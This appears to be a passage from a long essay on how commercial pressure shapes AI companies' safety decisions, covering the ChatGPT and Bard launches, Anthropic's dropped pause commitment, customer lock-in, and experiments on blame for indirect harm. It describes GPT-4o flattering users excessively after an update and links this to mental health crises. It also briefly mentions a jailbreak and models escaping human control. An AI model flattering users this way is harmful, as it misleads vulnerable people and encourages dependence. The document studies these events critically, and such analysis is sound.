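In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told their staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some employees, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in Tony (2023), *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* They had spent the year preparing GPT-4 for release in early 2023, and now had to revive a chatbot based on an older model. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and also thought that feedback from an early release would help them improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the order.

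Four people cited in a June 2026 Reuters report, carried by Inside Retail, said that Sam Altman ordered the release of ChatGPT after hearing rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic. The release came about four months before March 2023, when OpenAI had considered launching an assistant with GPT-4. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. Rumours about the unreleased product helped to start a rush despite Anthropic's caution.

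An account quoted by Willison (2023) says ChatGPT launched so quietly that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Others bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days. So some safety staff played no part in the launch, though others may have checked the model beforehand.

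Commercial staff had a small role in the release of ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the release team included Nick Turley, who had joined OpenAI that summer to help develop moneymaking products. But the chatbot was free, carried no advertising and cost OpenAI a few cents per conversation. The company announced a $20 subscription only about two months later. The executives feared a competitor, and nobody in these accounts mentions a sales target.

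According to another New York Times investigation, quoted by New Savanna (2023) and based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, large technology companies had been developing systems like ChatGPT for years but held them back because they feared rogue chatbots and economic and legal trouble. After ChatGPT's success, Google reportedly declared a "code red" because the chatbot threatened its dominance in search. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. According to a New York Times text preserved by News Sniffer, he turned to one of Google's senior lawyers, who had to persuade the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council "to throw off their customary caution".

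Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and launched it in March. Managers told the team to work at "Bard speed". *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* (Victor) reports that legal reviews of new features could take a day, and that staff finished in a week what might once have taken a quarter.

This is good evidence that a threat to a company's revenue can lead it to relax its reviews. It is weaker evidence that the reviews got worse, since they may have finished sooner because lawyers started them sooner. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and feared that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them. The order came from Pichai, and none of these accounts suggests that Google's sales staff asked for it.

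Three years later OpenAI was the company under threat, and Altman declared his own "code red" in December 2025 as Google's Gemini gained ground. OpenAI was hoping to raise another $100 billion, and Fortune (2025) noted that it had to keep increasing its subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Sales were now one of the reasons to hurry, which they had not been in 2022.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

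The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers update a model. They have it write answers to many prompts, score the answers with a set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

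OpenAI had several chances to notice before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI gave the users' opinion more weight than the experts' and released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people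 were using ChatGPT each week.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that commercial measures played a larger role. Turley was overseeing the update. OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023, despite some internal resistance, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week was an important measure. Four employees said that the winning version, known internally as HH, made people more likely to return daily. OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

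The two accounts also conflict on what the company knew. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the people who approved the release had less excuse for not knowing. OpenAI added the ratings partly to catch bad answers, and managers may have thought they were overruling a complaint about style. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the interpretation in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* that the update put immediate gratification ahead of potentially harmful outcomes.

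A growth engineer who runs such a test contributes more directly than an account executive, whose contribution has to pass through revenue, investors and an order for chips. Without a favourable result, OpenAI would have had little reason to release HH over its testers' doubts, so the result had high centrality in Lepora and Goodin's sense. The engineer may still have done nothing wrong, since she accurately reported what users preferred and somebody else decided how much those preferences should count.

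It is hard to establish how much harm the HH update did. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

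In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

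OpenAI already had reason to be wary of such a target. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. The memo shows that a commercial manager responded to a safer model's unpopularity by setting a growth target, but not that anyone removed a safeguard to reach it.

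### Competition and the training of GPT-5

Commercial pressure can also affect how a company trains a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and that competition helps explain why.

Developers first pre-train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then post-train it with example answers and rewards. Most models used to get a hundred times more computing power in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason through problems. On Epoch AI's rough figures, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same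 $2 million on post-training, a saving of nearly 90%.

OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, perhaps with better results, but Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have time. The methods needed many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and both take longer with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI believes OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

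The evidence for commercial pressure is weaker here than in the GPT-4o case, because Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's motives from estimated costs and the state of the competition. Epoch AI also mentions that OpenAI may have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, which would also be a commercial motive. There is no record of what sales staff did.

If Epoch AI is right, market pressure led to a smaller final training run and an earlier release. That might please critics who worry about the size of training runs, but not those who worry that stronger models are arriving too soon. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion, so it wasn't cutting back on research overall.

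### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the main promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Such a pause could do a company serious commercial harm, since its rivals might keep releasing better models in the meantime.

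Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces public safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and reports on risk every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

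- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer studies, including a large laboratory trial, had not shown that the risk was high.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now put more emphasis on competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

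This list does not include rival companies, though the third reason indirectly refers to them. Anthropic was more direct with the press, telling Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The new policy also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)).

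The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought this explanation was oversimplified but didn't seem wrong. He also reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

If Anthropic paused while OpenAI did not, it would probably lose customers, but it might also lose its influence over safety standards, which is central to the case for having a careful company at the frontier. Either concern would explain the decision, and Anthropic's statements don't separate them. These accounts also don't mention commercial staff playing any part. The staff's success may still have made the promise harder to keep, because a company has more to lose by pausing when it has large commitments to cloud providers and customers who can leave with little notice.

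Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Mowshowitz concludes from its October prospectus that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development on its own.

### Users who would not give up GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many devoted users were distraught. According to Futurism's *What Obsession?*, the company was completely surprised by how attached users had become to the older model's personality. Within days, Altman announced that paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again.

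OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that the company set the date for 13 February and that only 0.1% of users still used the model each day. He estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may be several times higher, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Some of them begged Altman to keep the model, and others tried to build copies using the version that OpenAI still supplied to software developers.

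These users' attachment to GPT-4o came partly from the training that made it agreeable. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some of them might grieve for it as they would for a friend. The growth teams who tested which versions brought people back each day may not have been aiming for this, but such tests tend to favour a chatbot that people would miss.

The protest delayed the retirement by about six months. During that time paying customers could still use a model with weaker protections for people in distress, so users' attachment made a less safe product harder to withdraw. But OpenAI eventually retired it despite thousands of messages. The 0.1% figure suggests that most people will use whatever model the company makes the default. It understates how many had liked GPT-4o, though, because free users could no longer choose it.

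### How dependence could keep an unsafe model in service

Business customers come to depend on a model more through software than through affection. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claims. Its engineers have written instructions tailored to the model, connected it to the payment system and tested it on thousands of old cases. Its lawyers have approved only that version. If the AI company withdraws the model overnight, the insurer must repeat much of this work before it can process claims normally, and may well demand compensation.

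A company that cares only about its own finances would withdraw a model when

**p × L > C**

where *p* is the chance that leaving the model in service causes a serious accident, *L* is what the accident would cost the company, and *C* is the cost of withdrawal. Say that *L* is $20 billion. If customers can switch to an older model in an afternoon, *C* might be $50 million, and the company would withdraw the model once the chance of an accident passed 0.25%. If thousands of customers are in the insurer's position and *C* is $1 billion, it would wait until the chance passed 5%. These figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. The more customers rely on a model, the more danger the company has reason to tolerate.

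*L* also leaves out most of the harm to the public, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Regulators are supposed to count that harm, but lock-in affects them too. A hospital that depends on a model can tell an official exactly how a ban would hurt it next week. The people who might be hurt in an accident can't make a similar case, because they don't know in advance who they are.

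In June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the Trump administration used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:23 on a Friday afternoon, which he says wreaked "all sorts of havoc". Officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which they had heard about from Amazon, a large commercial partner of Anthropic. Before the order, they had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. Users' dependence on the models therefore did not prevent a determined government from acting, though the disruption may make officials more reluctant next time.

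Companies also retire old models routinely. Anthropic lists this in its prospectus among the things that can go wrong for customers, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A planned retirement gives customers time to test a replacement, so it is a poor guide to how much an emergency withdrawal would hurt them. But it does give them a reason to build systems that keep working when the model changes.

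### Do businesses find it hard to leave?

According to Tully, the number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900 a year later. This twelvefold increase is mainly evidence of demand. It is weaker evidence of dependence, though it is sometimes taken as such, because a company can have many customers who could easily switch to a competitor.

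PitchBook's analysts, who study private companies for investors, argue that these customers would find it hard to leave. In a note written before the prospectus appeared, they put Claude Code's share of the corporate market for AI coding at 54%. Client firms have built it into the systems that test and release their software and into their compliance procedures. In the analysts' view, a lead on standard tests of ability lasts six to twelve months, but the cost of switching lasts longer. They think open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up in performance but don't offer the same integration.

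Commercial staff do much of the work that creates these costs. Forward deployed engineers connect the model to the client's systems, and account executives offer discounts in return for a minimum spend over several years. Such a contract ties the customer to Anthropic but not necessarily to a particular model. If Anthropic can substitute a safer model under the same contract, withdrawing a dangerous one costs Anthropic less, because the customer has less reason to leave during the disruption.

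There are many signs that customers switch easily, though. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage, and Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to cut its prices. According to Reuters, OpenAI led the market for about three years after launching ChatGPT, until Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, based on data from the payments company Ramp. Anthropic then had a difficult third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

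These shifts could overstate how many customers leave. A company can start paying Anthropic without dropping OpenAI, and in a growing market the leader can change even if nobody switches. A better test would be how long large customers take to replace one model with another in a system they already use, but these sources don't measure that.

Price is another reason to move. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open models were just as good. Many of these models are Chinese. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report in which the Republican chairs of two congressional committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of American adopters. The chairs also warn that removing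 the models later would take years. If so, firms may find these models harder to drop than to adopt. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall the copies that customers have downloaded.

Easy switching weakens the accusation of lock-in but strengthens the one about deployment pressure. If customers can leave in an afternoon, a company that delays a release for more safety tests may lose them to a rival that doesn't. The product marketers who write Anthropic's "battle cards" work in that kind of market. If customers can't leave, the company can delay without losing them, but withdrawing a model harms them more. A critic can make both accusations against the same firm, but should say which customers each one applies to, because an insurer with two years of software built around a model isn't free to leave the way a casual chatbot user is.

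### When caution wins customers, and when it costs them

Commercial aims can also favour safety. Rijo explains that Anthropic, in its prospectus, gives the written rules on safety and honesty that Claude is meant to follow as a reason businesses choose Claude. That is plausible, since a bank would not want a chatbot that makes up account balances. An account executive whose customers keep asking about reliability gives her company a reason to invest in reliability.

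Safety is also part of Anthropic's image. Hagey reports in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* that the company's brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which Amodei has likened to tobacco companies. But a seller's explanation of its success is weak evidence of why people buy, especially in a document meant to attract investors. Customers also pay for safety that benefits them. A bank would pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but it has little reason to pay to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because that would protect every other bank equally.

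Anthropic most clearly accepted a commercial cost in its dispute with the Pentagon. The government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. It warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

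These accounts don't say how much money the refusal cost Anthropic. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so the loss can't have been large compared with the growth of its other business, and some customers may have liked the company better for refusing. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as growing isolated by July in nearly every major fight over AI policy. OpenAI announced a deal to do classified work for the Pentagon, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. The refusal kept Anthropic out of work it considered wrong, but the government could still buy frontier AI from another company.

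Holding Claude back in 2022 may have cost Anthropic more. The company launched its chatbot a few months after ChatGPT and, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, have studied the release of language models as a case of costly signalling, in which an organisation shows its intentions by taking a loss it wouldn't accept if it were insincere. By that standard, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities at the time than its advertising.

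OpenAI has also turned business away. In 2020 some of its safety and policy researchers worried about Replika, an app built on its technology whose users were falling in love with their chatbots. The two companies parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In 2025, while OpenAI was trying to win back users who found GPT-5 cold, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. The change may have been meant to grow the consumer business, but it may also reflect a view some employees had argued for in the earlier debate, that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

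Anthropic's structure partly protects it from shareholders who want more revenue and less caution. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and lets a trust whose members have no financial stake elect most of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote down another refusal like the one to the Pentagon. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing power.

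## Experiments and surveys on blame for indirect or shared harm

An account executive at an AI company can contribute to public harm only through other people's decisions. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people assign less blame for harm caused indirectly, and whether they do more harm when they share responsibility for it. Participants judged imaginary companies and strangers in games, so the results apply to AI company staff only by analogy.

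### Harm through another company

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised prices, increasing some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. Merck still made the drugs and probably shared in the profit, but it had not raised the prices itself. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues based an experiment on this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), with 150 people recruited online. In one version, company X raises the price of a pill that cancer patients badly need from $3 to $9. In the other, it sells the rights to company Y, which raises the price from $3 to $15.

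People who read only one version rated X's behaviour from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). The average was 6.85 for the direct increase and 5.05 for the sale, although patients paid more after the sale than after the direct increase. People who read both versions together thought the sale was slightly worse. The same reversal appeared in stories about toxic land and a coal-fired power station.

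One reason to be lenient is that X might not have known, or been able to control, what Y would do. Paharia and colleagues therefore reran the drug case with a final price of $9 in every version. 518 Kentucky residents each read one version, and 43 people in Massachusetts rated all four.

| What company X did | Rating when read alone | Rating when compared |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
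| Sold the drug to Y, which raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing Y would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired Y to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

An account executive who knows where her customers' money goes but doesn't decide how to use it is most like company X in the version where it sold the drug knowing that the buyer would raise the price. People who read only that version were still clearly more lenient than those who read about X raising the price itself. People who compared the versions gave X almost no credit for leaving the increase to somebody else, although with only 43 raters the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. X also had more power than the account executive does, because it could have kept the drug and left the price alone, whereas she can't stop a training run by turning down a contract.

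### Punishing people who let someone else decide

Company X was fictional, and ratings cost nothing to give. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) used a game with real money, which 64 people played in groups of four. The first player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary. A fourth player could take away some or all of the first player's money. The fourth player took $5.22 on average when the first player kept the $10, and $4.30 when the first player sold the right for $10, which also left the poorer player with nothing.

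The effect is modest and not universal. Only 36 of the 64 punishers ever treated the direct route more harshly, and in a related game about taking money, an intermediary made no reliable difference. Coffman also found that people reward charity less when it passes through an intermediary. If that carries over to AI companies, an account executive whose sales pay for safety research would also get less credit for it.

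Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, found a much larger effect among students in Zurich. Player A could split 20 points fairly (five for each of four players), split them unfairly (nine each for A and player B, one each for the other two), or let B choose between the two splits. One of the two remaining players could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth about $2.40. The table shows what A and B lost on average after an unfair split.

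| Who made the unfair choice | Points lost by A | Points lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A let him decide | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after A let it decide | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| B, when A could only be fair or let B decide | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Some leniency towards an A who let B decide was reasonable, because 60% of Bs then chose the fair split. But the die also had a 60% chance of producing the fair split, and A lost more than twice as much when he left the decision to the die as when he left it to B. Much of the leniency therefore seems to depend on having another person to blame.

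People took advantage of this: 56% of As let B decide when somebody could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could. Letting B decide also earned A the most on average, 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Executives who let a product manager decide on a doubtful release might escape blame in the same way.

The account executive has no decision to hand over. She is more like B when A makes the unfair choice. B gains from that choice without having any say in it, and punishers took only 0.75 points from him. But unlike B, she can leave, and her work helps pay for the models.

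Being powerless doesn't always protect people from blame. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* describes a similar game in which using the intermediary rules out a fair result. Punishers were still more lenient toward the first player and took more from the intermediary. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that people may blame someone who carries out another's decision because that person thinks about how to achieve the goal and causes the outcome directly. Both reasons apply better to an engineer who runs the training than to someone who sells the finished model.

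Bartling and Fischbacher also compared predictors of punishment. Their own measure assigns responsibility according to how much each player's choice raises the chance of the unfair split. In the version where A can only choose the fair split or let B decide, observers expected 62% of As to let B decide and 39% of those Bs to choose the unfair split. The chance of an unfair split is therefore about 24% before anyone moves. A raises it to 39% by letting B decide, and B raises it to 100% by choosing the unfair split. A therefore bears about a fifth of the responsibility, or 15 of the 76 percentage points. Across the games, this measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for one based on intentions and 21% for one based only on the outcome.

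But a measure that predicts punishment well may not show how much blame someone deserves. Suppose a training run is already 90% likely, the account executive's sales make it 91% likely, and the company's leaders then make it certain by approving it. She contributed one of the last ten percentage points, so the measure makes her 10% responsible. If the run had started out only 10% likely, adding one point would have made her about 1% responsible. It is hard to see why she should deserve roughly ten times as much blame when the run was almost certain to happen without her.

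### Doing harm that others may do anyway

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), people chose between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The 252 participants, mostly university students, first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Then 124 participants each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices, and the experimenters killed eight mice if at least one member took the money. Everyone who chose the money received €10, whatever the others did.

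Significantly more people chose the money in groups than alone. In all 16 groups at least one person did so, which meant that everyone who refused gave up €10 without saving a mouse. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

This doesn't necessarily mean that people behave worse in a crowd, because a refusal saves the eight mice only if the other seven people also refuse. If each of them is 50% likely to refuse, there is a less than 1% chance that all seven will, and taking the money causes about 0.06 deaths on average. If each is 90% likely to refuse, the chance is 48% and taking the money causes nearly four deaths on average, much worse than killing one mouse alone. Someone who follows Kagan's argument and counts expected deaths should therefore be more willing to take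 the money in a group only if she thinks each of the others is less than about 74% likely to refuse. Falk and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose killing when they thought their own choice was more likely to matter.

In a second experiment, a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer replaced the mice, and again people were more selfish in groups. They became even more selfish when they played again. When people decided in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that an earlier player had taken it. Someone who joins an AI company is in a similar position, because she knows that others have already decided to train frontier models.

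Falk and colleagues call this reasoning "replacement logic" and quote Andrew Fastow, who helped hide huge losses as Enron's chief financial officer. Fastow said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but added that this "doesn't excuse it". Filling a job like his takes only one willing person, as does killing the mice. Funding is different, because if half of an AI company's sales staff refused to sell, the other half might not be able to replace all the lost revenue, and the company could have less to spend on training.

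### Whom AI experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk rated 24 dangers. They also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each danger, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the dangers, while members of the public affected by AI mostly had 2 or 3.

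The experts were mainly rating who should act, not who deserves blame. Saeri and colleagues combined three things in one rating: an actor's obligation to address a risk, its skills and resources for doing so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A fire brigade would score highly for addressing house fires even though it doesn't cause them. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also had medians of 4 or 5 for most risks, though they don't train the models.

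The experts also rated kinds of organisation, not the people who work in them, so a rating of 5 for a developer doesn't show how to divide responsibility among its executives, researchers and sales staff. The closest match to a remote contributor is a provider of computing power or data, which training requires. The experts gave these providers comparatively low responsibility, but disagreed about how far to hold them responsible for some risks. Saeri and colleagues call disagreements of this kind "largely normative" because they depend on how much weight to give direct and indirect causes, which more data would not settle.

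The study gives the risk premise more direct support. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% on average from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. But only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated it, and they may be unusually worried about it. Even an accurate estimate would leave open whether the benefits of frontier AI justify the danger.

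### Whether indirect harm deserves less blame

Paharia and colleagues argue that leniency towards indirect harm is a bias. People changed their verdict when they could compare the cases, and those who rated a single case seem not to have considered the company's motives. In a further experiment with 142 people, some were told before rating X that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad press. They gave it an average of 5.42, compared with 4.40 from those who were told only after rating it. Paharia and colleagues concede that comparing cases isn't always better, because people can focus on whatever is easiest to compare, such as the size of a price rise.

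The ratings may also exaggerate the inconsistency. People who read about a sale may judge it against other business deals, while people who read about a price rise may judge it against other price rises. The two groups could then give different scores without disagreeing about which company behaved worse. Coffman's results are a further difficulty, because each of his punishers considered 27 direct and indirect outcomes and many were still more lenient towards the indirect ones. This leniency also persisted among 24 people in a version he called the Reflection Treatment.

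An account executive and her critic can therefore both cite these experiments, she as evidence that people accept distance as an excuse and the critic as evidence that distance misleads them. A careful judge would separate distance from the limited control and influence that usually come with it. The account executive has little control over training, and her effect on it is small and uncertain, which are good reasons to blame her less than someone who decides to train the next model. The route the money takes is a much weaker reason. Suppose she sent the $8.5 million left from a large contract directly to the research team, with exactly the same effect on training as when it passes through the company's accounts. If her conduct then seems much worse, even though she knows and intends the same things, that reaction is probably a bias.

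Correcting for bias could also reduce a salesperson's blame. People sometimes punish an intermediary who has no real choice, and customers may be angrier with the salesperson they have met than with the executives who set her targets. Punishment is also an imperfect measure of blame. In Coffman's game, 188 of the 844 punishments left the first player with exactly $5, the same as the punisher, so some people may only have wanted to even out the money.

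Most people can be wrong about a moral question, so even a perfect measure of what they think would not establish what the account executive deserves. The experiments also differ from her case because participants knew that patients paid more for a drug or that a mouse died, whereas people disagree about whether her frontier AI company wrongs anyone at all.

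## Testimony and career advice about commercial jobs

What an account executive and her colleagues say about their work can show what she had heard about the dangers when she took her job and how she reasoned about them, which financial accounts and experiments can't. This testimony therefore bears directly on the knowledge premise. It is much weaker evidence for the risk premise, because selling a model doesn't teach anyone how likely it is to escape human control.

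Insiders also have money at stake. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires or worth tens of millions of dollars. Someone whose shares will buy her a house has a strong motive to conclude that her company does good. According to 80,000 Hours, pay that rewards people for staying, known as "golden handcuffs", also keeps some of them in a job after they think they should leave. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that most employees who praise their company are honest, but warns that companies select people who believe in what they are doing.

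Some companies have discouraged criticism more directly. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or even reveal that the agreements existed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an Effective Altruism Forum site, relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic concealed similar clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the outcry over OpenAI's. Staff may also be careful about what they say without such a clause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He showed the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

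Former employees can speak more freely, but they aren't neutral either. They may have quarrelled with a manager, joined a rival or started a project that benefits from publicity.

### What commercial staff have said

Sales and product staff have said very little in public about whether their work is wrong. The best evidence of their views is the list of signatures on a July 2026 statement, in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. At least nine of the named signers give sales or go-to-market titles, including two account executives at Anthropic and its head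 of small and medium-sized business.

Nine people are about 1% of the named signers, while go-to-market jobs made up nearly a third of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI in March. The gap may not mean that sales staff worry less, since hundreds of signers gave no job title. Signing also took little courage for an account executive, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed. Nor did she admit wrongdoing by signing, since someone can want the option of slowing down later and still think that today's training is acceptable.

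People other than these nine wrote nearly all of the 70 public comments on the list. An operations manager at Anthropic, whose work is also removed from training, wrote that companies were trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. She called this "insane and suicidal", especially without international rules. A technical deployment lead at Google doubted that people could get this right at present and wanted time to check the risks. Another Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race and so making a catastrophe more likely. All three still had their jobs when they signed. This is good evidence that people outside the research teams can know about the alleged dangers and stay, but it doesn't show that most of them have thought about the matter.

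Even people close to the research may not have thought much about the risks. In a discussion under Eevee's *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), Søren Elverlin described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party. The developer worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%, but seemed to have given safety little thought. This is one conversation retold by a critic, so it is weak evidence about anyone else. But it suggests that people can know about the risks without having thought much about them, which a survey would miss if it asked sales staff only whether they had heard of the risks.

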